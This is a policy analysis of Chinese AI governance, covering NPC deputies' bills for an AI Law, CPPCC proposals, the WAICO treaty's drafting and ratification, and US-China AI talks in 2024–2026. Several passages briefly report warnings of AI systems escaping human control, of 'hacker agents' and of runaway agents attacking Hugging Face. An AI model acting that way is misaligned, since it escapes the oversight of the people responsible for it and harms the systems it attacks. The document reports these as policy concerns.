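Deputies submitted an average of 465 bills a year between 2013 and 2022, 298 in 2024 and 269 in 2025. Of the 2025 bills, 268 proposed legislation. The 226 bills submitted in 2026 were the fewest in at least two decades, according to *2025 Recording & Review Report* (Changhao, 2026).

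The most likely cause is stricter checking before deputies submit anything. *May 2025* (Changhao, 2025) traces this to the NPC Standing Committee's yearly plans for its work with deputies. Since 2020, the committee has arranged for government agencies and courts to brief deputies, explain their priorities and recommend topics. It also helps deputies meet "political standards and quality standards", and since 2023 the delegations seem to have done more of the vetting. Suggestions have not become less common, probably because they need no co-signers and deputies acting alone are harder to supervise.

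A deputy whose AI proposal annoys a ministry may therefore hear the ministry's objections before collecting 30 signatures. The published list of bills probably understates how much deputies disagree with the government. More than half of the legislative bills in 2026 concerned laws already on the five-year plan.

### What the committee answered on an AI Law

Deputies asked for an AI Law in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The NPC's Education, Science, Culture and Public Health Committee handled the 2023 and 2024 bills.

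| Session | What the bill asked for | Year-end answer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Protection of human rights, rules on AI ethics, a regulatory framework, international cooperation | Agencies had done early research, including on privacy and liability; a law could join an annual plan "when the conditions are ripe" |
| March 2024, Fang Yan and others | Rules on developing and using AI, especially to protect state secrets and prevent AI-driven espionage | The Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the drafting and had a "framework draft" |
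| March 2025, Quan Heng and others | Support for industry, four risk categories, social impact assessments, liability and compensation | No meaningful update, according to Changhao |

The 2024 answer names a drafter for the AI Law, which the State Council's legislative plans have never done. Based on that answer, the Ministry of Science and Technology is the most likely author of any text that existed at the end of 2024, ahead of the Ministry of Justice, the NDRC and the Cyberspace Administration.

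The science ministry may have lost the lead since then. In 2025 the State Council dropped the title "AI Law" from its plan and made the NDRC the coordinator of "AI Plus". The officials who spoke most about the law in 2026 came from the Ministry of Justice, the NDRC and the legislature's own staff. The term "framework draft" suggests an outline rather than a finished bill, but it is unclear how complete such a draft is.

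Quan Heng, who submitted the 2025 bill, is Party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and sits in the Shanghai delegation. His name (权衡) is also the Chinese word for "weigh", so translation software can render it as a verb.

The NPC does not publish the text of deputies' bills, but the newspaper Legal Daily described this one, and Geopolitechs summarised the article in English. Quan wanted the state to spend more on AI research, design financial policies for the industry and recruit skilled people. The law would sort AI systems into four risk categories, from prohibited to low-risk, with different rules for the developers of each. It would also define illegal acts, set out who is liable and provide for compensation.

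Shanghai already had a regulation promoting the AI industry, but Quan argued for a national law partly because local regulations ranked too low to deal with a technology that people use across regions. He also wanted "fault-tolerance mechanisms", which would presumably protect companies from harsh punishment for some honest mistakes.

Legal Daily ran the story on its front page on 17 June 2025, a month after the State Council dropped the AI Law from its plan, and the NPC's website reposted it the same day. The legislature was evidently willing to keep the idea in public view, even though its own plan included only research and drafting on AI legislation.

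In February 2026, Changhao left the AI Law out of a roundup of the committees' 2025 reports because the reports contained no meaningful update on it. The science ministry may have stopped drafting the law, handed the work to another body, or continued without saying so.

In a study described by NPC Observer, the law professor Xing Binwen read the committees' reports on 10,072 bills from deputies between 1983 and 2015. He argued that even a routine reply can be useful, because deputies who keep asking for the same law make the responsible agencies disclose their progress every year and can help build agreement on difficult bills.

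Deputies' requests can take many years to lead to a new law. Deputies spent years asking for a law to replace the household registration rules of 1958, which restrict where people can settle. An NPC committee admitted in 2002 that the rules were out of date. The new law became a formal project in a five-year plan only in 2023, and the police ministry had begun drafting it by the end of 2024.

### How the CPPCC handles a proposal

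A CPPCC proposal (提案) is written advice, and it does not need 30 signatures. Under the Guizhou provincial CPPCC's rules on proposals, revised in 2024 and based partly on the national rules, individual members, political parties, people's organisations and the CPPCC's own committees can submit proposals. A review committee then decides which ones to accept. Each accepted proposal goes to a body that has to handle it and reply in writing.

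A ministry must reply to a member's proposal but does not have to agree with it. It can thank the member, list what it has already done and promise to study the rest.

A few proposals get more attention. The national CPPCC chose 76 "key proposals" in 2025 and coordinated oversight of how officials handled both these and the ordinary ones, according to China Daily's *2025 highlights* (2026). Roughly one in 67 accepted proposals made the list. A member whose AI proposal is chosen probably has a much better chance of a serious discussion with the ministry.

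The CPPCC also gave awards to 100 outstanding proposals for 2025, 68 by individual members and 32 by groups such as the non-Communist parties. China Daily's *CPPCC National Committee announces outstanding proposals of 2025* (2026) describes the winners as closely aligned with the Party's central work. The CPPCC publishes suggested topics as well, so members have several reasons to work on subjects the leadership already cares about.

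Chen Zhouwang and Zhao Wenjie of Fudan University studied proposals that Shanghai's CPPCC published on its website between 2012 and 2020. *以协商实现治理* (2021) found that proposals can bring public concerns to officials, help officials find workable policies, and let members discuss how those policies are carried out. It also found that quality varied widely between topics, and that members who wrote many proposals did not necessarily write good ones. The CPPCC chose which proposals to publish, so the full set may well have been weaker as a whole.

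In March 2025, Lü Hongbing, a CPPCC member and senior figure in the national lawyers' association, called for the State Council to issue a regulation on generative AI without waiting for a full law. He told Global Times (*It's imperative to ramp up generative AI legislation to support tech innovation*, 2025) about cases from legal practice in which families had asked whether a former employer could make AI videos of a dead relative, and fraudsters had used AI to imitate the faces and voices of old classmates.

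Lü's regulation would put "socialist core values" at its centre and set out the duties of developers, service providers and users. Developers would have to filter their training data and remove unsuitable material from existing models. They would not need permission for every copyrighted work they trained on, but they would pay royalties for commercial use.

The State Council has not taken up the idea in that form, and its 2026 plan lists no regulation on generative AI. Ministries have instead continued to make narrower rules, such as the April 2026 measures on AI companions.

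### Two meetings under Wang Huning

The CPPCC also holds meetings where members can speak to officials directly. Its chairman, Wang Huning, led one on AI in industry on 26 April 2024. Members and outside experts joined by video link. They recommended stronger research and independent innovation, more uses for AI, and large models built for particular industries, according to Xinhua's *CPPCC members discuss AI application* (2024). Xinhua did not name the speakers or any ministry, or mention safety in its summary of their advice.

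Wang chaired another meeting, on "AI Plus", on 31 July 2026, the day after the Politburo called for deeper implementation of the policy. Twelve members spoke, and officials from the NDRC, the science ministry and the industry ministry gave briefings and held discussions with them, according to the CPPCC National Committee's *CPPCC members discuss advancing 'AI Plus' initiative* (2026). Six CPPCC vice-chairpersons attended, including Hu Chunhua. The published account does not include the twelve members' names.

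This time the members said more about risk. They asked for better regulation, regular risk monitoring and early warning, wider use of AI, and more international cooperation. But officials had used similar language since Xi's speech to the Politburo in April 2025, and a monitoring system was already in the Five-Year Plan, so the members were supporting existing policy more than proposing new policy.

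At the start, Wang called "AI Plus" a major strategic decision of the Party's Central Committee and told members to concentrate on the tasks in the Five-Year Plan. This left them free to advise on how to carry out the policy, but with little room to question whether the country should have it.

The officials from the three ministries at the meeting were worth persuading about funding, research and industry. The account does not mention anyone from the Cyberspace Administration, so members who wanted stricter chatbot rules would have had to reach that agency another way, such as through a written proposal.

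### Hackers, sandboxes and emergency drills

Some of the advice in March 2026 was more specific. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* describes three warnings about AI and hacking from that month's sessions. Zhou Hongyi, a CPPCC member who founded the cybersecurity company 360, warned of "hacker agents", AI programs that could carry out attacks. (The newsletter misprints his surname as "Hou", but gives the correct Chinese, 周鸿祎.)

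Qi Xiangdong, another CPPCC member and the chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, said that AI systems were gaining "superhuman" abilities and wide permissions, and could escape human control. He said they could also let people carry out cyberattacks that they now lack the skill for.

The third warning came from Zong Qiang, an NPC deputy from China Telecom. He worried about malicious code written by AI and about fake voices in live phone calls, which he said were pushing the success rate of fraud close to 100 percent. That figure is hard to believe for fraud in general, but a convincing copy of a relative's voice could make a scam more effective. All three men wanted defenders to use AI too, and Zong also asked for a dedicated law.

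Miao Wei, a former minister of industry and information technology who sits on the CPPCC's Standing Committee, gave the government the most detailed advice. In a People's Daily article, he recommended regulatory sandboxes for AI products. He wanted several departments to set up a joint system for AI emergencies and practise it in regular drills. He also called for international cooperation against cybercrime, because attacks can cross borders.

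The draft Five-Year Plan already included sandboxes and emergency response when the session opened, so Miao did not introduce either idea. Drills would be a useful addition, though, because the plan does not name an agency to run its emergency system. A drill would quickly show whether the police, the internet regulator and the telecoms companies knew who was in charge.

The plan's wording on AI regulation did not change during the session. Miao may still have influenced how officials will carry out the plan, since a former minister probably knows many of the people responsible. Zhou and Qi have less obvious access to officials, but they run companies that defend networks against the attacks they described.

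### Founders with something to sell

360 and Qi-Anxin also stand to gain if the government takes the advice, because a policy of using AI in cyber defence would create customers for them. Their founders may still be entirely right about the threat.

Zhou has made other proposals that could help AI companies like his own. According to Lv and Zhu in *Chinese Tech Execs Propose Policies to Promote AI Use, Inference Computing Power*, Zhou asked the government to plan a national network of computing centres for inference, the work a trained model does when it answers users. He also wanted support for Chinese chips designed for inference. He argued that "billions of intelligent agents" would need far more computing power than China had.

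The same article describes a closer match between a proposal and a company's business. Guo Yufeng, a CPPCC member and deputy general manager of the processor maker Phytium, said that less than 40 percent of the core software and hardware in China's high-end industrial control systems was domestic. He called for power and chemical plants to test complete Chinese systems, from the chip to the application, and for a mechanism to compensate for the risks of switching. These measures would help factories buy the kind of product Phytium sells.

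Guo also wanted clearer laws on who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, who owns what AI produces, and what AI agents may do. These requests are less obviously in Phytium's interest. A proposal that would cost the proposer's own company money would be even stronger evidence of public spirit, but none of the proposals by Zhou, Qi or Guo clearly does that.

The CPPCC treats its members' business experience as useful. At the July 2026 meeting, Wang asked the scientists and entrepreneurs among them to use their professional knowledge and play a larger part in "AI Plus". A ministry reading Guo's proposal can easily see where he works, but it may find it harder to judge whether his 40 percent figure justifies subsidies, especially if its other advice comes from companies in the same industry.

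An NPC seat can benefit a deputy's company even if the government ignores the deputy's proposals. In a 2014 article, *The Returns to Office in a "Rubber Stamp" Parliament*, Rory Truex compared companies whose chief executives sat in the NPC between 2008 and 2012 with similar companies that had no seat. He estimated that a seat added about 1.5 percentage points to a company's yearly stock returns and 3 to 4 points to its operating profit margin.

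Truex found that the gains came mainly from the reputation a seat gives a company, not necessarily from influence over policy. His figures cover NPC deputies, and Zhou, Qi and Guo, who sit in the CPPCC, may not gain as much. But his findings offer founders another reason to publicise a proposal, since news coverage can improve a company's reputation before any ministry replies.

### Did Quan Heng's bill lead to a rule?

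Seven months after Quan submitted his bill, the NPC Standing Committee added an AI article to the Cybersecurity Law. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and setting standards for AI ethics, two things Quan wanted.

The article leaves out most of what made Quan's bill distinctive, including risk categories, social impact assessments, liability rules and compensation. The parts that match were also in the State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, so the drafters could have taken them from there. The Constitution and Law Committee's account of who asked for the article does not mention deputies' bills. The timing fits, but there is no evidence that Quan influenced the article.

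The same problem comes up with a deputy's request in March 2024 for a national plan on artificial general intelligence (*Deputy calls for national plan for AGI development in the country*, China Daily, 2024). Two years later, the Five-Year Plan included a line on "exploring pathways" to general AI. But a Politburo meeting had already used the term in 2023, and one line is much less than the separate plan the deputy wanted.

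The government was already working on AI's effect on jobs when deputy Ma Yide proposed in March 2026 that officials assess it. China Policy's *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* (2026) reports that the Party's Central Committee called for better employment impact assessments in October 2025, and that the labour ministry announced in January 2026 that it would issue documents on how AI affects employment. Ma could still affect the details, such as which companies have to report job losses.

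The evidence of influence is stronger for other laws. NPC Observer found that a 2021 deputies' bill on protecting the fertile black soil of northeast China prompted the NPC's agriculture committee to draft a law and submit it that year. In 2007 the NPC Standing Committee based most of an amendment to the Civil Procedure Law on a deputies' bill from a few months earlier. The bill's lead sponsor, Jiang Bixin, was president of Hunan's high court and had the legal experience to write a usable text.

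No deputies' bill has done that since. Deputies would have little trouble drafting an AI law, because law professors have been publishing complete drafts since 2023. Thirty deputies could attach one of these drafts to a bill next March, but the committee would still ask the ministries for their views.

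## The World AI Cooperation Organization, from proposal to ratification

On 6 November 2026 the NPC Standing Committee ratified an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its seat in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organization in July 2025. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China a year later, alongside representatives of 28 other countries. The legislature could accept or reject the signed text but could not reword it.

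### From a list of principles to a treaty

Xi Jinping put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 as a statement of principles, without creating an institution. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) identifies two of those principles as groundwork for WAICO. The first is that countries should respect each other's sovereignty when they deploy AI. The second is that they should develop AI as a global public good under the United Nations framework, to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

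On 26 July 2025 Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China wanted to set up a world AI cooperation organization (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). The conference released the Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence the same day. The plan describes AI as an international public good (English text in Digital Watch, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It also promises to help the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, with "truly accessing and utilizing AI" (quoted in Chatham House, *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, 2026).

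The proposal was still vague. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described a platform for governments, technology companies, universities and international organisations, with a charter that had not been made public. But the eventual treaty allows only states as members.

SESEC credits Li with the idea for the organization, while CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from a Slovak research institute, credits Xi. Li announced the plan, but a premier would hardly propose a new international organization without Xi's approval, and the principles came from Xi's initiative. Xi promoted the plan himself at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025.

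Preparations sped up in the summer of 2026. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the State Council Information Office presented a white paper on global governance on 17 June. The white paper called for both a global AI cooperation organization and UN-led AI governance, according to TRT World's *China calls for global AI body, greater Global South representation*. The government has since presented the two as compatible, although WAICO is not part of the UN.

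### Wang Yi's three posts

Wang Yi signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, identifies him as a Politburo member and foreign minister. He also heads the office of the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. The commission sets the direction of foreign policy, and its office prepares the decisions and checks that ministries carry them out. The 2018 reform created both this commission and the Party's permanent cybersecurity commission.

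The foreign ministry belongs to the State Council, so a foreign minister with no other post would answer to the premier and take guidance from the head of the Party's foreign affairs office. Wang is both foreign minister and head of that office, so he can help shape a policy in the Party and then carry it out as minister. He also has a vote in the Politburo, which approves the general direction.

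Only Wang's state post mattered for the signature. A foreign minister can sign a treaty without special written authority from his government, and Wang signed for the Chinese government, not the Party. His Party posts mattered more during the year of preparation, and they are partly why other governments, including Washington's, treat him as speaking for more than his ministry.

### From 29 signatories to 38 founding members

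UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. Pakistan and Laos each sent a deputy prime minister who is also foreign minister, Kazakhstan sent a deputy prime minister in charge of AI, and Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from the presidential office. Xi announced the organization's establishment the next day.

Eight more countries signed two weeks later, bringing the total to 37. Dominica's ambassador signed on 30 July, and representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, had put the number of founding members at 38, Xinhua reported, though he did not name the latest one.

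| Region, as SESEC sorts the members | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | 13 | 3 |
| Africa | 10 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 1 |
| Europe | 2 | 1 |

Countries became founding members by signing, but a signature normally shows only that a government accepts the text and intends to join. The country is bound only once it ratifies. China was the first to do so, which means the other 37 founding members had not yet ratified when the NPC Standing Committee voted.

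A Chinese science exchange centre, cited by SESEC, estimated that the first 37 members covered nearly half the world's territory and population. China makes up a large part of both. The list does not include the United States, India or any member of the European Union. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* treats India's absence as a strategic choice. Thailand is also absent, although its prime minister spoke at the conference. A Chinese official told Chatham House that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly with countries from the Global South.

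### What the members agreed to

The fullest legal account of the agreement comes from a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, Magliveras (2026). Under Article 2, the members are to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all, expand cooperation on fair terms, narrow the gap in access to the technology, and deal with its risks together. Article 3 limits the work to civilian AI. It gives the organization these functions:

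- matching members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them;
- training and other help with building up members' own abilities;
- coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- joint research and open-source development;
- promoting global governance that fits with the UN's work;
- cooperating with other international organizations.

The first function is less neutral than it looks. Most members have limited technology of their own, as SESEC points out, so China would be the main supplier in most matches, at least at first. SESEC also reports that the organization is to advance "AI+" initiatives suited to each country, so the State Council's slogan for the domestic economy has become part of China's foreign policy.

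The organization has only two main organs, a Council of all members that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its yearly plenary session, taking fair geographical spread into account, but Magliveras found no details of the chairperson's powers. The Council can also create working groups and admit observers, including states that do not want to join.

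Two-thirds of all members must be present for a decision. Members first try to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 founding members ratify and each has one vote, the quorum would be 26, and 18 of those 26 could pass a decision. Magliveras describes no veto or extra votes for China. China's influence would have to come from other sources, such as being the host, the main source of technology and probably the largest voluntary funder.

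Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization pay yearly contributions on a scale based on the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. Members' level of development and ability to pay may also affect how much they owe. The organization can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from joint projects. Its Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organization's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore pay for a training programme if the Council agreed, and the members would have to judge whether the programme was mainly training or marketing.

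The organization has its seat in Shanghai. SESEC describes it and the World Data Organization in Beijing as two Chinese centres for international technology governance. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has offered to host an office for Central Asia, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

Any state may apply to join, but the Council must approve its membership. A member can leave with at least a year's notice but still has to pay what it owes.

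The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras thinks the low number was meant to get the organization started early. With three members, two would make a quorum and could decide everything if they agreed, so he warns that the organization would be little more than a bilateral arrangement. After China's ratification, two more were needed. Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a Xinhua story in a Botswanan newspaper, had announced the organization's creation in July, but Guo was still talking about "preparations" for it on 9 November.

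### Safety in the agreement

The members commit to addressing AI's risks together and to promoting AI that is "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safe" or "secure", and the English wording uses both, so the organization's work should cover both faulty models and hostile users, though it excludes military AI.

None of the functions that Magliveras lists involves testing models, inspecting companies, reporting accidents or limiting what developers may build. The closest is coordinating governance rules and technical standards, which a working group could in principle use to write a shared safety test. Chinese chatbot companies have far more detailed duties under China's domestic rules.

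Magliveras suggests that the organization could produce binding principles without negotiating another treaty. That is possible, but the functions he describes mostly involve aligning, sharing and promoting, so members would probably be free to ignore a standard they disliked. If so, the organization would influence safety mainly by making some standards familiar and easy to adopt.

Xi's speech on 17 July 2026 went further than the treaty. According to Chatham House, he called for laws, technological monitoring and emergency response systems, much as he had told the Politburo in April 2025. Chatham House also describes human control over AI as part of China's vision, as opposed to systems that train themselves and escape that control. It adds that in China, "human control" in practice means control by Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. The two kinds of control can overlap,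 since a regulator that can switch off a system has some control over it, whatever else the regulator uses that power for.

The treaty closely follows Chinese policy. According to the foreign ministry's summary, it aims to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", the same words used in the Xi directive that the legislature's spokesman cited for the Cybersecurity Law's AI article.

Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, says the organization could improve AI safety. She cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to prompt into breaking their own rules than comparable Western ones. If the organization encouraged stricter testing of Chinese models, users in many countries would benefit. China would have to want this, since its companies would bear most of the cost.

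### How China ratifies a treaty

The constitution and a 1990 law on treaty procedure divide treaty-making among the State Council, the NPC and the president. The State Council negotiates and signs treaties, usually through the foreign ministry. Minor agreements don't have to go to the NPC, but its Standing Committee must decide whether to ratify treaties and "important agreements", including those whose terms call for ratification.

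| Step | Who acts | What happened with WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | A representative of the government | Wang Yi signed on 16 July 2026 |
| Submission | The foreign ministry sends the treaty to the State Council, which asks the NPC Standing Committee to ratify it | Took place before the November session ended; date not announced in Xinhua's reports |
| Review | Members of the NPC Standing Committee discuss it, normally with advice from the NPC's Foreign Affairs Committee | The Council of Chairpersons heard a report on 4 November |
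| Decision | A majority of all members of the NPC Standing Committee | Adopted on 6 November |
| Ratification | The president, following the decision; the foreign minister countersigns the document | Follows the vote |
| Deposit | The foreign ministry delivers the document to whoever keeps the treaty's records | Follows ratification by the president |

On 4 November, the Council of Chairpersons heard a report on the members' deliberations, reviewed a draft decision and sent it back to the full Standing Committee, according to Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026). Xinhua did not name the committee that produced the report or describe any disagreement. Two days later the members voted on the decision at the session's closing meeting, though Xinhua gave no vote count. At the same meeting they passed a law against cross-border corruption and a revised Water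 Law, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

The NPC Standing Committee's one-sentence decision, as published by Xinhua, ratifies the agreement that the government's representative signed in Shanghai on 16 July. It contains no reservation, which is a statement that a country will not accept part of a treaty, and no declaration about how China understands the agreement. China had little reason to add either, since it had proposed the organization and would host it.

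None of the six presidential orders Xi signed the same day covered the treaty. Five were for laws and amendments, and one was for the removal of a minister. Ratification has its own document, which the president signs and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, countersigns. Wang therefore signs near both the beginning and the end of the process.

The process took less than four months from signature to vote, much less than a law with three readings usually needs. The legislature could move quickly because it had little to settle. Members had edited the Cybersecurity Law's AI article, but they could not edit this text because any change would have meant going back to 37 other governments. Anyone in China who wanted different wording had to persuade the negotiators before 16 July, and the government published no draft for comment.

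The legislature could still have refused or delayed ratification, but there is no sign that anyone considered it. A refusal would have embarrassed Xi, who had announced the organization in front of foreign leaders. Guo told reporters that ratifying first showed China's sincerity and firm commitment. The vote gave other signatories a reason to ratify, which was probably its main practical effect.

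### Help for poorer countries

The Chinese government's main argument is that poorer countries risk missing the benefits of AI. According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), the foreign ministry called the proposal a response to the wishes of the Global South and said it should close the AI divide and put the technology to good use. CGTN used similar terms in June 2026. In November Guo promised that the organization would focus on practical cooperation and training for these countries.

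Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and a Chinese AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training is modest. Even if only the other 37 founding members shared the places, each would get about 27 a year. The treaty doesn't require China to provide any of this help, so China could have promised it without founding the organization.

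Similarly, Blablová says that on present evidence the organization is a "container" for work China already does with individual countries. She thinks it may serve China mostly by giving it more partners and more openings for Chinese AI.

Membership is still attractive. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked at the conference for wider access to advanced models and computing power, which China can offer. Just before the conference, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and adapt. Chatham House reported that it ranked third on one index of model performance and cost much less to run than the leading American models. Chatham House argues that few governments would pay attention to Beijing's ideas on governance without models like this.

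That offer depends on Chinese companies continuing to give models away. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, writes in the CEIAS collection that companies that release their models freely find it hard to charge much for them and may run short of money to keep up. A government that joined mainly for cheap models would have good reason to watch both issues.

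### A rival to Western-led forums

Critics worry more about the organization's role in setting rules. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, calls it part of a Chinese strategy of building parallel institutions. He argues that Beijing's emphasis on "cyber sovereignty" means letting governments control information without much regard for human rights law. He thinks China can make its own approach look normal by training officials, setting standards and convening governments, without replacing existing forums, and that members can then promote that approach elsewhere. He finds Serbia's membership especially worrying for Europe.

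*Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative* (2026), from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, also presents the organization as an alternative to Western AI standards. Ukraine is hardly neutral, since it is at war with Russia, a founding member. But SESEC, which has no such stake, likewise sees the organization as an attempt to build a different structure for governing AI instead of accepting existing rules. SESEC describes it as a developing-country counterpart to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a forum linked to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies.

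The critics could point to Xi's statement that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", which Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, took as aimed at the United States.

Article 3 of the agreement gives this criticism a basis, because it makes coordinating rules and standards one of the organization's functions. It does not show that the standards will be Chinese. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have their own interests, and a two-thirds vote could go against China. Blablová doubts that documents will matter most. She expects norms to spread with Chinese models and equipment, because a ministry that builds its services on a Chinese system will tend to adopt its safety settings and technical standards. If she is right, critics who watch only the Council's resolutions could miss most of China's influence.

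### A supplement to the United Nations

In response to the charge of rivalry, Beijing says the organization will support the UN. The agreement adopts the purposes of the UN Charter and directs the organization to promote convergence with the UN's own AI process. Guterres called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said every nation needed "a seat at the table".

His support makes it harder to describe the organization as an attack on the UN, but it does not put the organization under UN control. The UN has its own bodies on AI, a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Magliveras thinks they are unlikely to lead to binding rules, and that this makes a separate organization more important. If the organization produced detailed standards while the UN was still talking, diplomats would find it hard to leave them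 out of the UN's discussions.

A supplement could thus become a means of influence. Blablová expects WAICO's members to form a "standing constituency" for China's positions at the UN, where 38 countries make up about a fifth of the General Assembly. Caster adds that China prefers the parts of the UN process run by governments to those that include companies and civil society. WAICO fits that preference because its Council consists of states.

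The agreement's text supports China's account, which emphasizes training and UN cooperation. Critics rely more on China's past conduct and the organization's likely dependence on Chinese technology. Both accounts could be right, because courses that teach officials to use AI can also teach them which rules to write. The organization's first budget would be better evidence than the speeches, especially how much money goes to training and to standards, and how much comes from China.

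## Talks with the United States on AI and who speaks for China

The head of a foreign ministry department led China's delegation at its first government talks on AI with the United States, in Geneva in May 2024. A vice-premier led the delegation at the next round, held in New York in September 2026 as part of a trade negotiation. Between the two rounds, the countries' presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

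### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to start the talks when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Foreign Minister Wang Yi attended, as did Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee who runs Xi's office. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI systems. The Chinese account listed a government dialogue on AI among the meeting's results without stating its purpose. In January 2024 Wang and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, agreed to hold the first meeting that spring.

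Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese delegation in Geneva on 14 May. The Americans sent two officials who worked on technology full time, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Yang brought staff from the science and industry ministries, the planning commission (NDRC), the Cyberspace Administration and the Party's foreign affairs office.

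The two sides explained how they saw the risks and what they were doing about them at home, but issued no joint statement. Afterwards the Chinese foreign ministry said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China had stated its "stern position" on American restrictions. The White House called the talks candid and constructive, and said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Wang and Sullivan discussed a second round in August, but it had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

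Biden and Xi met again, in Lima, on 16 November 2024, with Cai and Wang also returning on the Chinese side. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons and for militaries to develop AI prudently and responsibly. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment on nuclear weapons in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to match it.

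The statement is short and provides no way to verify compliance. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so either country could still let AI sort radar data or suggest targets to the people who decide. But it was a change for China, which had attended a summit on military AI in Seoul two months earlier and declined to endorse the resulting blueprint.

### The trade negotiators take over

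After Donald Trump returned to office, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took over most of the business between the two governments. They met five times between May and October 2025, mainly to discuss tariffs, rare earths and technology controls. When Xi and Trump met in Busan on 30 October, the Chinese account listed AI among several promising fields for cooperation. Trump told reporters they had discussed chips. The meeting produced a trade truce but no talks on AI safety.

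The presidents met three more times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

When asked on 7 September whether talks on AI were coming, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication, Phoenix TV (2026) reported. American officials were more open. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026), summarising an Axios report, said Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted to discuss shared risks and expected to cover both open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. An American official said it made sense for Bessent to lead because he and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, were in charge of China policy.

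He Lifeng met the US team in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered AI in one sentence, at the end of a report about trade. Four days later, the commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", in the words of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Yang had already held talks on AI with the United States outside that mechanism, in Geneva two years before.

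Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI safety incidents, and wanted a shared understanding of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and non-state hackers. The Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026) reported that he also mentioned a recent attack by runaway agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and blamed OpenAI's management for it.

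Both governments confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel on 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the governments had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

### What Wang said in October and Xi in November

On 23 October Wang Yi said that China and the United States had "both the capability and the responsibility" to develop and govern AI together. He wanted them to discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide, and to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The Chinese version, as the Hong Kong Economic Journal quoted it from the ministry's website, also calls both countries "first-tier" in AI, a phrase that Xinhua's English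 report omits. Xinhua translates the verb *guankong* as "govern", but "manage and control" is closer.

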